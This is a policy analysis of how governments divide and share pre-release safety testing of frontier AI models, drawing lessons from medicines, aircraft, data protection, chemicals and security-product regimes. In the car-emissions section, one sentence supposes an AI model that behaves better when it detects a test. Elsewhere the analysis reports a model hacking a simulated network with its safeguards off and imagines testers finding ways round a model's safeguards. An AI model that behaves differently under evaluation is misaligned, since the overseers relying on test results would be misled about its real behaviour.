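Several commentators thought the British arrangement had been weak from the start. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on the UK institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led group of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

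Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote instead that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. This would help with a reluctant developer, but much less with one whose own government has told it to wait, because a British law would meet the same conflict as the EU's law. Britain could threaten to keep the finished product off its market, but that would be a drastic step for a few days of testing.

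The remaining access also depended on politics. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech differently. Byrne was not speaking for the administration, and there is no sign that the issue influenced its request. But a government that needs another government's permission has to expect unrelated complaints to come up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute also build up British testing firms and do more research that doesn't depend on early access.

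### November's launches

After the dispute, The Next Web suggested that the Mythos 5.1 case would look like an exception if Anthropic gave its next frontier model to the UK institute before release. Anthropic released that model on 9 November, but it is still unclear whether the institute received it before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes. Those programmes are for users and don't show whether any government tested the model before the launch.

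The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better. On 1 December, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The designers had reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

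The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says in its abstract that the models' cyber safeguards were off, unlike in public use, so OpenAI was probably giving the institute special access again by the end of November. The abstract doesn't say whether the tests began before the launch, so it doesn't show that pre-release access has returned.

### What decided access

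The demands of testing on developers' staff and schedules seem to have had very little effect on who got access first in 2026. Anthropic had supported the UK institute at earlier launches. In June it expanded its commitments to the US government, offering earlier access to models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant allocation of computing capacity, so it could probably have supported one experienced British team as well. Staffing and scheduling might still have mattered if ten governments had asked for access at once.

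The danger of the model doesn't explain who got access either. Security concerns mattered mainly when a government or developer acted on them. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Yet the UK institute tested Astra before release and did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which was released two days earlier.

In the spring, Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos. The US government had not yet restricted the model, the Commission had no power to demand access, and Anthropic gave the model to the UK institute but not to ENISA. From 12 June, access depended on the US government's consent. The export ban blocked Anthropic's existing offer to ENISA, which then waited while Anthropic coordinated with the administration. The EU's legal power may have shortened that wait, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

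Access to Mythos 5.1 probably also depended on the home government, although the public evidence is incomplete. Politico reported the White House request more than three weeks after the release, and it is unclear when Anthropic received it. It is also unclear why the British got Astra if the policy applied to every frontier model. American officials may have finished testing Astra first, or OpenAI may have given the British access before the request arrived. Anthropic may also have had more reason to be cautious than OpenAI. It was in a legal battle with the US defence department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and it had already lost the use of two models for over two weeks.

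None of this needed legal force after June. The request to withhold models from Britain was not binding and the review in the June order is voluntary, but a developer that remembers the export ban has good reason to comply with both.

### Testing second without the first tester's findings

The White House request would have had the two governments test in sequence, with the Americans first. A lead tester also goes first, but it passes its findings on to the other governments. Under the White House request, the second government would have had to wait and might then have had to start without the American findings.

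| Arrangement | When the second government starts | What it receives | Tests the developer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel access | with the first | its own access | two |
| Sequence without findings | after the first has finished | its own access, later | two |
| Sequence with findings | after the first has finished | its own access and the first tester's findings | two, the second probably shorter |
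| Lead tester | it does not test | the lead tester's findings | one |

If the first government doesn't share its findings with the second, testing in sequence therefore saves the developer no work, and it takes longer than testing in parallel. Suppose the Americans use their full 30 days and the British need 14. Both would finish by day 30 if they tested in parallel, but the British would finish on day 44 if they went second. If the developer launched on day 35, the British would get only five days before release, and if it launched on day 30 they would get none, while the Americans would still get their full 30. The wait would be shorter if the Americans needed only a week, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, but the order doesn't guarantee the second tester a minimum amount of time.

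Testing second has some advantages. The developer may have fixed the flaws that the first tester found, so the second tester works on a version closer to the released one. Testers who have not seen the first results also stay more independent, though testing in parallel would achieve that too.

Sharing the first government's findings would make the second government's test much more useful. Suppose the Americans find six ways round a model's safeguards and the developer fixes five. If the British had the list, they could check the fixes on the first day, assess how dangerous the sixth was and spend the rest of their time on attacks the Americans had not tried. Without it, they might spend several of their 14 days rediscovering the sixth and trying the other five, which no longer work.

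Britain may not get those findings through its memorandum with the US centre, because the NSA now judges models' hacking ability and the June order doesn't require it to share the results with any ally. Other governments are in an even weaker position. A Kenyan official who learns that a model has been through American review knows only that the United States protected its own systems and then did not stop the release.

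## One authority assesses for the others: medicines, aircraft and data protection

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have divided assessments between countries for decades, and the EU has done something similar for data protection since 2018. One authority leads and does most of the work. The others usually learn far more than the fact that a review took place, and they keep some power to disagree.

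| Field | Who leads | What the others receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in the EU | Two experts from different countries, chosen mainly for their teams' expertise | Both assessment reports | The European Commission, on the advice of a committee from all member states |
| Cancer medicines (Project Orbis) | The US regulator | Its reviews and, for some medicines, a place in its meetings | Each country for itself |
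| Aircraft | The authority of the manufacturer's home country | The certificate, and evidence on the points they check | Each authority for itself |
| Data protection in the EU | The authority of the country where the company has its main EU base | A draft decision | The lead, unless another authority objects and a joint board overrules it |

### Medicines in the EU: two assessors

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually sends one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Most of the evidence comes from trials that the company paid for, so the assessors check data instead of producing it. The committee responsible has one member from each EU country, one each from Iceland and Norway, and up to five extra experts. According to EMA, the committee appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from different countries for each new medicine. Each forms a team, mainly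 from their own national agency, and the two teams assess the application independently.

EMA's *Procedural advice* (2025) on appointing rapporteurs sets out the rules for choosing the pair. Members volunteer, and the committee's chair compares their teams' scientific competence, experience, quality controls and ability to deliver on time. If teams are equally good, the chair tries to spread the work evenly. The company's home country is not among the criteria. EU law also bars governments from giving their experts instructions that conflict with the task.

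EMA's rules address a conflict of interest that can arise when companies ask it how to design their trials. An expert who gave that advice might later be reluctant to criticise the results. After a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, EMA tightened the rules so that at least one of the two assessors must not have coordinated such advice for the same product. A government institute would face a similar conflict if it tested AI safeguards that it had helped a developer build.

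Both assessment reports go to every member of the committee, with a list of proposed questions for the company. The members consult colleagues at home and comment, and peer reviewers check the reasoning. They merge the two reports into one, and the committee sends its questions by day 120. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company answers. The assessors update their report, the members comment again, and the committee usually sends a second, shorter list of questions by day 180. It must adopt its opinion by day 210. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* puts the whole process at around a year, including the pauses.

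The committee agrees unanimously in 90% of cases and otherwise decides by majority. If members disagree with the outcome, EMA publishes their names and opinions with the assessment. The high rate of agreement could mean that discussion resolves most disputes, or that members tend to defer to the two rapporteurs who did the assessment. EMA says the committee sometimes disagrees with its rapporteurs, but not how often. A company that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask for a second examination, in which two new assessors review the same evidence in up to 60 days. The committee only advises the European Commission, which makes the binding decision within 67 days of receiving the advice, according to EMA. That decision applies throughout the EU.

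Two full assessments take a lot of work, and EMA has cut back the second one when staff were short. From May 2021, during the pandemic, the co-rapporteur wrote a critique of the rapporteur's report for many medicines instead of a separate assessment, according to a presentation for EMA by Palmi and Castelnovo. EMA also dropped the peer reviewers. It kept the full second assessment for COVID-19 products, advanced therapies, very complex applications and second examinations. Someone who starts from another team's report is more likely to miss what that team missed than someone who starts from the data, so the critique saved work but was less independent than a full second assessment.

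A second assessor can also replace the first if the first withdraws. When Britain left the EU, other countries had to take over the medicines for which a British expert was rapporteur, or lead assessor. *Brexit*, a trade article about the handover, reports that for new medicines with a full application, the co-rapporteur became rapporteur, up to a limit of ten products per national agency. An AI testing arrangement with a single lead would have no second assessor to take over if the lead's government withdrew.

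EMA's assessment timetable is much too slow to copy for AI. EMA says a reform of EU medicines law will shorten the assessment from 210 active days to 180, partly by reducing its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the changes will phase in over two years, until 2028. Even then, a developer that releases a new version every ten weeks would have released two more by day 180.

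### Cancer medicines: joint review, separate decisions

In Project Orbis, regulators from several countries review the same cancer medicine, but each makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started the project in May 2019 with Canada and Australia. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre and set up the project, explains in *Reflections on 25 Years of Global Oncology* (2025) that companies had been applying in the United States first and reaching smaller countries months or years later, or never. Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil, Britain and Israel had joined by July 2021, and the partners listed in the FDA's *Project Orbis* now include Japan.

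The FDA coordinates the choice of medicines. It or the company proposes an application, and the partners say whether they are interested and have the staff. The company can choose how many of them to include, as long as there are at least two regulators and one is the FDA. What a partner then receives depends on when the company applies there. Health Canada's *Project Orbis* describes three types:

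- In type A, the company applies to the partner within 30 days of applying to the FDA. The regulators share reviews, exchange questions and meet while they work.
- In type B, the company applies later. The partner gets the FDA's reports and can join some of the meetings.
- In type C, the FDA has already approved the medicine and sends its completed review.

Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025) report in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* that Type C is the most common, so many "joint" reviews consist of one regulator reading another's finished work.

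Even in the first two types, the FDA does the whole review itself, as usual. The project therefore saves the FDA no work, and coordinating it takes extra staff. Pazdur names staff numbers as one limit on the project's growth. The partners gain more, because a smaller agency can question the FDA's separate teams for breast cancer, lung cancer and other specialities without employing its own specialists.

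Project Orbis received 60 applications in its first year, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. By July 2025 it had handled 633 applications for 79 products, counting each country's application separately. Skerritt and colleagues count differently, apparently treating new uses of an existing drug as separate approvals. By their count, the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis by early September 2024. At least one partner had approved 88 of these, with Canada approving 70 and Australia 64. By the end of 2025 Canada had reviewed nearly 80, according to *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*.

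Skerritt and colleagues also report how timing differed between Orbis medicines and other cancer medicines. The first column of figures shows how much less time companies left between applying to the FDA and applying to the partner when the medicine was in Orbis.

| Regulator | Wait for the application | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days shorter | 23 days longer |
| Switzerland | 233 days shorter | 120 days shorter |
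| Canada | 165 days shorter | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days shorter | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days shorter | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days shorter | 94 days shorter |

All six regulators received applications sooner, but only three reviewed them faster. The most consistent benefit of Orbis was earlier access to the company's file, which most governments lack in AI. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of medicines, because Orbis takes important ones that regulators would hurry anyway. The paper's affiliations include the drug company Eli Lilly, which benefits from faster approvals, but the timing figures come from published analyses by a separate research centre.

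#### Dividing the file instead of copying the review

The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain run another scheme, the Access Consortium, which does save work by splitting each application between them. Usually only one agency reviews each main technical part (manufacturing, laboratory studies and clinical trials), and the others check its report. The company gets a single list of questions, and each country still decides for itself. Its members had approved 60 new active substances this way by the end of 2023.

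For Access medicines, companies applied 257 to 374 days earlier than for other medicines, depending on the country. Reviews were 102 days shorter in Switzerland but only five days shorter in Canada. During the pandemic, the members judged this way of working too slow for COVID-19 products and only exchanged information about them. Medium-sized AI institutes could divide a test in the same way, with one taking biology and another hacking. But they would need time to plan the division, and they would have very little if the model was due to launch in a week.

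### How regulators exchange confidential files

Regulators in Orbis can show each other company secrets because they have two kinds of written permission. The first is a commitment between the regulators. In the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, signed in 2017, the British regulator certifies that it has the legal authority to keep FDA material secret. It promises not to publish any without the owner's written permission or the FDA's confirmation that the material is no longer confidential. It must also warn the FDA if a court or legislature tries to get the material, or if a change in British law would weaken the promise. The commitment covers trade secrets and designated national security information.

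The second permission comes from the company, which signs a separate letter for each foreign regulator. The FDA's model letter lets the agency share any data about an application, including trade secrets, and the company agrees not to hold the agency responsible for any resulting harm. In a type A review, the company consents before anyone knows the outcome, so it cannot hold back only the bad findings.

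Under the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), a partner must report a suspected leak within a day of discovering it. The FDA can stop sharing information while it investigates, and propose ending the commitment if it doubts that the partner can keep information confidential. Passing a file to another agency of the same government counts as a leak if that agency has not signed a confidentiality commitment. A similar rule for AI would bar a testing institute from forwarding a developer's file to its country's intelligence service without permission.

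The commitment with Britain creates no rights or obligations in international law. Britain's incentive to honour it is the prospect of losing future files. The FDA chooses what to send, so a partner has no remedy if the FDA stops. Agreements also take time to put in place, which is one reason Pazdur thinks letting more countries rely on finished reviews may be more achievable than adding full partners.

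Regulators outside these schemes depend on what a lead authority is willing to release. Skerritt and colleagues find that these regulators rely mainly on EMA's assessments because unredacted FDA reports are hard to get and few Japanese reports are translated. The FDA is usually the first to approve a new medicine, but even an early, expert assessment is of limited use to regulators who cannot read the reasoning behind it.

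### Aircraft: relying on the certifying authority

When a manufacturer designs an airliner, the aviation authority of its home country certifies that the design is safe. Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate by examining some parts of the design themselves and accepting the certifying authority's findings on the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing aircraft, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus aircraft. Each validates the other's certificates under a US-EU agreement that took effect in May 2011.

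Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, EASA was checking less and less of what the FAA approved. In September 2017, for example, the two authorities revised their procedures to make more use of each other's expertise, the safety magazine ISHN reported. Both had already approved the MAX by then, so this revision did not cause the failure that followed.

#### What happened with the 737 MAX

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor's reading was wrong, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

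The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. EASA and the other validating authorities had accepted the FAA's findings on systems that the agreement left to the FAA, so they had not caught the error either. In the earlier formula for two testers, their misses in those areas were almost perfectly correlated with the FAA's. A dozen approvals of the same aircraft could therefore amount to only one independent check.

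The validating authorities could still act on their own when they had reason to. EASA banned the MAX from European airspace on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it. According to the aviation news service AIN (2019), EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA had to certify all of Boeing's design changes without delegating any of this work to the FAA, review safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA, fully understand both accidents, and make sure that pilots had adequate training. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said that "everything that is safety-critical has to be seen and validated by us".

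A team of 20 worked on this for almost 20 months, according to Airport Technology. Aviation Today (2021) reports that EASA's final order was nearly identical to the FAA's. The main differences were that EASA explicitly let pilots stop a false stall warning from shaking the controls and banned the autopilot for some high-precision landings. Boeing also promised EASA that it would propose further safety improvements, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

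The work, which took up to 400 person-months, may have achieved more than it appears to. EASA describes its assessment as independent but made in close cooperation with the FAA and Boeing, so EASA's questions may have shaped the American order before either authority published one. The agreement between them was also useful in itself, because after the crashes the FAA's word alone would have reassured few European passengers.

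#### How European reliance changed

In January 2021, Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would do more independent review. The National reported that the change would also apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. AIN (2021) described the change as a move away from the established practice of relying on the FAA.

Two members of the US Congress wrote to the transport secretary to complain that EASA was abandoning this practice, and the head of the FAA told them that he took Ky's remarks seriously, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). EASA also took a more independent approach to Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Flottau and Broderick's *Ky* reports that EASA, the FAA and Boeing eventually agreed on a road map for certifying it.

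Reliance continued, but more selectively. The current US–EU procedures date from June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. EASA publishes a list of technical subjects that particularly concern it when it validates American designs. Its *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* (2025) runs to 20 pages and is updated with experience. The December 2025 revision, for example, added multicore processors. For small aeroplanes, EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS-23* includes criteria for classifying a project, such as whether the manufacturer uses a new method to show that a design complies.

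A government that relied on another's AI tests could publish a similar list. It might accept the lead government's scores on standard hacking tests but always ask for the records of tests on a new kind of safeguard. The lead government would know in advance which evidence to keep, and the second government would assign its few specialists to the tests where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed because the method is unfamiliar.

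The FAA needs EASA to accept Boeing's aircraft, and EASA needs the FAA to accept Airbus's, so each has a reason to answer the other's questions. This mutual dependence would be hard to reproduce in AI testing, because Britain or Japan would be asking for evidence on American models without equally important models of its own to offer in return.

### Data protection: the lead where the company is based

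Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU. Many American technology companies, including Meta, Google and Apple, have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead authority.

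A company can therefore influence who regulates it by choosing where to set up. OpenAI had no EU establishment in spring 2023, so Italy's authority could act alone when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. In February 2024 it made its Irish company responsible for users in Europe, and Ireland's authority became its lead regulator for data protection.

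The lead authority investigates and must send the other authorities concerned its relevant information and a draft decision. They have four weeks to object and must give reasons. If the lead revises the draft, they get two more weeks. If none of them objects, the draft binds them and the lead. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to settle it by a two-thirds majority. If it can't, it has another two weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead must follow the Board's ruling in its final decision.

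#### The disputes over Ireland

Other authorities have used this right to change several of Ireland's largest decisions. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 over how clearly it told people what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected, the Board ordered Ireland to reconsider, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021.

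In another case, Ireland accepted in its draft decision Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The Board disagreed, and in January 2023 Ireland announced fines of €390 million, more than four years after the complaints were made in May 2018. In May 2023, Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although Ireland's draft had proposed no fine.

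In these cases, most of the delay came before the objections. The draft decision on WhatsApp took two years, and the dispute over it took about nine months. The draft on Meta's advertising took more than three years, and the rest of the procedure just over a year. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases Ireland led were still unresolved. That was only three years after the law took effect, when many complex cases would still have been open in any country.

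Critics of Ireland's data protection authority suspect that it was lenient with companies that bring the country jobs and tax revenue. The overturned drafts show that it was more lenient than its peers in some very large cases, but they don't show why. It also had an unusual number of hard cases against companies that could afford long legal fights. More recently, the other authorities have raised no objections to some of its biggest draft decisions, including fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025.

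The right to object to a draft decision is of little use until the lead authority writes one. But the law lets other authorities take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. Norway did this in July 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from personalising advertising without users' consent. The Board later had the ban extended across the European Economic Area. Objecting authorities also depend on the lead's investigation for facts. In the advertising case, the Board ordered Ireland to investigate further. Ireland challenged the order in court and lost in January 2025, two years after announcing the fines.

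#### The reform of procedure

The EU adopted new rules for these cases in late 2025, and they apply from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more months for complex cases. It will have to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues early in the investigation, so they can argue about its scope before the lead has spent years on it.

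The reform addresses slowness with deadlines and disagreement with earlier consultation, but a company's choice of country still determines which authority leads the investigation. In AI testing, governments would need to raise objections even earlier. A two-week test may leave no time to rerun anything, so the other governments would have to comment on the test plan before the lead government had access to the model.

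### Conditions for relying on a lead

The record of these arrangements suggests four conditions for letting one authority assess for the others: a duty to pass on findings, a right to object, a second assessor, and a rule for choosing the lead authority that does not always favour the company's home country. Only the EU's system for medicines meets all four, though its second assessment is sometimes just a critique of the first.

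The lead authority's duty to share its work has to be legal because its willingness to share can change. EMA's committee members and Europe's data protection authorities are entitled to the lead's work. Orbis partners have no such right, so the FDA could withhold its reviews from them without breaking any obligation. The duty also has to cover the evidence and reasoning, not only the verdict. Before the MAX crashes, other authorities had the FAA's certificate, but it did not show that the FAA had barely examined the software.

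A right to object needs a deadline and a consequence. In data protection, an unresolved objection goes to a board that can overrule the lead authority. In aviation and Orbis, an authority that disagrees can refuse its own approval. The UK institute does not grant approvals, so a binding vote or veto would make little sense for it. Publishing dissenting opinions, as EMA does, or a right to have the lead authority rerun a disputed test would suit it better.

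The second assessor guards against the lead's mistakes. With two assessors, a developer with five launches a year would support ten rounds of testing, instead of the 50 needed if ten governments each tested every model. On the earlier illustrative figures, two teams that work independently would also protect the other eight governments better than ten teams that share the same habits. The two independent teams would both miss the same danger 9% of the time, compared with 24% for all ten teams.

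The hardest condition to meet in AI is the rule for choosing the lead authority. In aviation and data protection, the lead is the authority where the company is based, and in Orbis it is always the FDA. A similar rule would make the United States the lead for all five developers that its centre works with. The home authority often knows a company best and can get information from it most easily, but it also has the strongest reasons to protect the company, and its government can cut off the other authorities. EMA's committee can assign an American company's medicine to assessors from Portugal and Sweden because EU law governs access to the EU market and binds every member state. The ten members of the Network share no such law, so a British or Japanese lead for an American model would need the developer's consent and, since June 2026, in practice the White House's as well.

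## Accepting another country's test results: chemicals, security products and medical devices

Governments can also avoid repeating each other's work without appointing a lead authority. In several industries, they have agreed to accept tests and inspections done properly in any participating country. The company usually chooses where to have the work done.

### From raw data to final decisions

A government can accept another country's raw measurements, its final verdict, or something in between. The table starts with the weakest form of recognition, under which the receiving government has to judge the most for itself.

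| What a government accepts | What it still does itself | Example | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Interprets the data and decides | Chemicals | The full record of a model's answers |
| A test report | Decides whether a product that passed is good enough for its purpose | Security products | A report on a model's hacking ability |
| An inspection | Decides about the product, trusting the inspector's view of the company | Medical devices, medicine factories | An audit of a developer's safety procedures |
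| A final decision | Applies it | Cars in the EU | Another government's ruling that a model may go on sale |

The EU's system for cars shows the risk of accepting another country's final decisions. Once one member state approves a model of car, the others must let dealers sell it. In 2016 German investigators concluded that some Fiat diesels weakened their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test, which lasted about 20. Italy had approved the cars and defended them, so Germany had to ask the European Commission to mediate. The EU has since given the Commission and the member states more power to check cars already on sale. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would cause a similar problem for any government bound by another's approval.

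A government can rely on another's work at every level, since it can treat even a final decision as evidence and still make its own. Agreements also differ in whether they require members to accept each other's work. A regulator in Project Orbis may use or ignore the American review of a cancer medicine. Members of the chemicals system must accept each other's data but may draw different conclusions from it.

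### Chemicals: shared data, separate conclusions

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it has to give regulators studies of the pesticide's effects on people, animals, soil and water. Some of these studies take years and use hundreds of animals, so repeating them in every country would be slow, expensive and hard to justify.

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally requires the organisation's members, mostly rich countries, to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and rules on laboratory practice.

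The OECD's collection of more than 160 test methods covers physical properties, effects on health and the environment, and residues in food. A method typically specifies details such as the species, the doses and what to measure, so that regulators can compare results from different laboratories. The OECD has changed the collection almost every year. Since 2018 a specialist committee has been able to approve the changes, which previously needed approval from the OECD's governing council.

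The rules on laboratory practice are meant to make the data trustworthy. One study director takes responsibility for each study and approves a written plan at the start. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory keeps its raw data, so an inspector can trace a number in the report back to the original measurement. The United States wrote its own rules of this kind in 1978, after its regulators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large American testing company, had fabricated safety data.

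Each country runs a monitoring programme whose inspectors visit laboratories and audit finished studies. The OECD organises evaluations of these programmes by inspectors from other countries. A Canadian regulator can therefore rely on Indian inspectors' checks of a laboratory in India instead of assessing it itself.

All 38 OECD members take part, as do Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. A country outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant after the OECD has evaluated its monitoring programme. Until then it has to accept the other countries' data, but they don't have to accept its data. Full participation can be limited to some products. The OECD counts Argentina as a full participant only for industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries don't have to accept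 its laboratories' studies of medicines.

Governments that accept each other's test results still decide for themselves which studies a company must submit, what the results mean and whether to allow the product. Two countries can accept the same study of a weedkiller, and one can ban the weedkiller while the other allows its sale.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its environment, health and safety programme, which includes this system but also does other work, saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Earlier estimates, adjusted for inflation, were about €90 million in 1998 and €177 million in 2010. Some of the increase since 2010 may be due to broader coverage, since the OECD says its latest report covers more of the programme. The figure still leaves out medicines, which also need extensive laboratory testing. According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*,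 the 2010 estimate was net of what it cost countries to take part and the OECD to run the programme. The OECD is measuring the value of its own work, but even a fraction of €309 million would be a substantial saving.

Accepting another country's test data while drawing their own conclusions would suit governments that test AI, because they disagree more about acceptable risk than about what a model did in a test. But they would have to share the full test record, which is what developers and security agencies most want to keep confidential. Chemical companies avoid most of this problem because they commission the studies themselves and send them to each regulator, whereas an AI institute may need the developer's permission to share its record.

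### Security products: recognition up to a limit

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. A manufacturer states what its product is supposed to protect against, and a licensed laboratory tests those claims. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1999, the other member countries accept the certificate without a new evaluation.

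Common Criteria had 36 member countries in January 2026. Eighteen issue certificates, and the other 18 only accept them. Seven of the ten members of the AI testing Network are issuers: the United States, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Britain only accepts certificates. The standard's annual conference scheduled a signing ceremony for new members in September 2026 (ICCC, *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*, 2026), so membership may have grown since January.

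Recognition spreads the cost of an evaluation over many markets. The evaluation company atsec (2012) points out that a customer who wants an evaluation outside the Arrangement must pay the whole cost.

#### Why the members lowered the limit

The standard has seven assurance levels. At the lowest, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as its documents describe. At higher levels, it examines the design and some of the source code and searches harder for weaknesses. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. Since the 2014 reform, they have recognised them only up to level 2, though recognition can still extend to level 4 if the product meets an agreed profile.

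A profile sets out the security requirements for one kind of product, such as a firewall, and how laboratories should test for them. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write it together. Two laboratories that each decide how to attack a firewall may do very different work and still award the same certificate. The profile's detailed instructions leave them less to decide, so their work should be much the same.

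The official reason for the reform was to raise the general security of certified products without making them much more expensive or greatly delaying their release. The members also wanted comparable and reproducible results. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a critic says more bluntly that some countries had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. Because atsec sold evaluations, it had an interest in the outcome. But the two explanations are compatible, since members would have had little need for more comparable results if they had already trusted each other's. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), every country supported the profiles, but two objected to the new limit.

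A smaller group of European countries, known as SOG-IS, continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher assurance levels, especially for smart cards. Similarly, all ten members of the Network could accept each other's results from simple automated tests, and a few close partners could also accept each other's red-teaming results.

#### Slow rules and members who stopped testing

The reform took five years. The committee proposed it in September 2012, 26 countries ratified it in September 2014, and a three-year transition followed. Writing a profile can also take years. Common Criteria's *News and Events* shows that the group for dedicated security components (protected parts of a device that store its keys) held its first call in April 2016 and published its first profile in September 2020. A developer with a new model every ten weeks would release more than 20 between those two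 dates.

Some governments found that issuing certificates was not worth the effort. Singapore left the Arrangement in 2015 because it could not fund the work properly, rejoined the next year to accept certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019, saying that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to security and that there was little demand from British companies. New Zealand stopped in 2021. All three could still use the other members' results. A government that cannot staff an AI testing team could join a recognition agreement on the same terms.

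Two other limits matter for AI. Certificates stay on the Arrangement's main list for five years, which is reasonable for a firewall but far too long for a frontier model. Members may also decline to recognise a certificate when the product will protect classified information. After a quarter of a century, members still keep this exception for national security, and governments also treat the hacking abilities of AI models as a national security matter.

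The EU has complicated recognition by replacing its members' national schemes with a common one. According to atsec, the national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026. ENISA explains that the Arrangement's other members recognise certificates from the common scheme as before if they come from a public body that already belongs to it. They recognise a certificate from a commercial body only if a government authority oversees that particular certificate. ENISA calls this a short-term solution and says that full mutual recognition needs more work. Leaders of the national schemes were due to discuss the problem in October 2026 at the ICCC panel *Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition* (2026).

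### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

Regulators want to know that a factory making pacemakers or insulin pumps controls its production and investigates complaints. A manufacturer that exports to five countries could receive five sets of inspectors checking much the same records. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* describes a single audit that covers the relevant requirements of the regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

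The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors check the manufacturer's quality controls against an international standard and each country's additional rules. They grade each failing by seriousness and send the regulators a report. If they find fraud or a threat to public health, they must warn the regulators within five working days. Each regulator then decides for itself what to do about the factory and the device.

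A manufacturer that pays its own auditor could look for a lenient one. Regulators guard against this mainly by assessing the auditing organisations, including by watching them at work, and withdrawing approval from any that fall short. An AI developer that hired its own evaluator would create the same conflict of interest, which would require a similar check.

The programme took about five years to set up. An international forum of regulators started planning it in 2012, and the regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. They concluded from a June 2017 report that the programme worked. By June 2025 it covered 7,357 facilities, 4.2% more than a year earlier, according to *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026).

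Other regulators can take part without full membership. Affiliates can use the reports but do not run the programme. They include Kenya, South Korea, Israel and Mexico, and Malaysia's Medical Device Authority joined them in September 2025. The EU, Britain, Singapore and a World Health Organization programme are observers.

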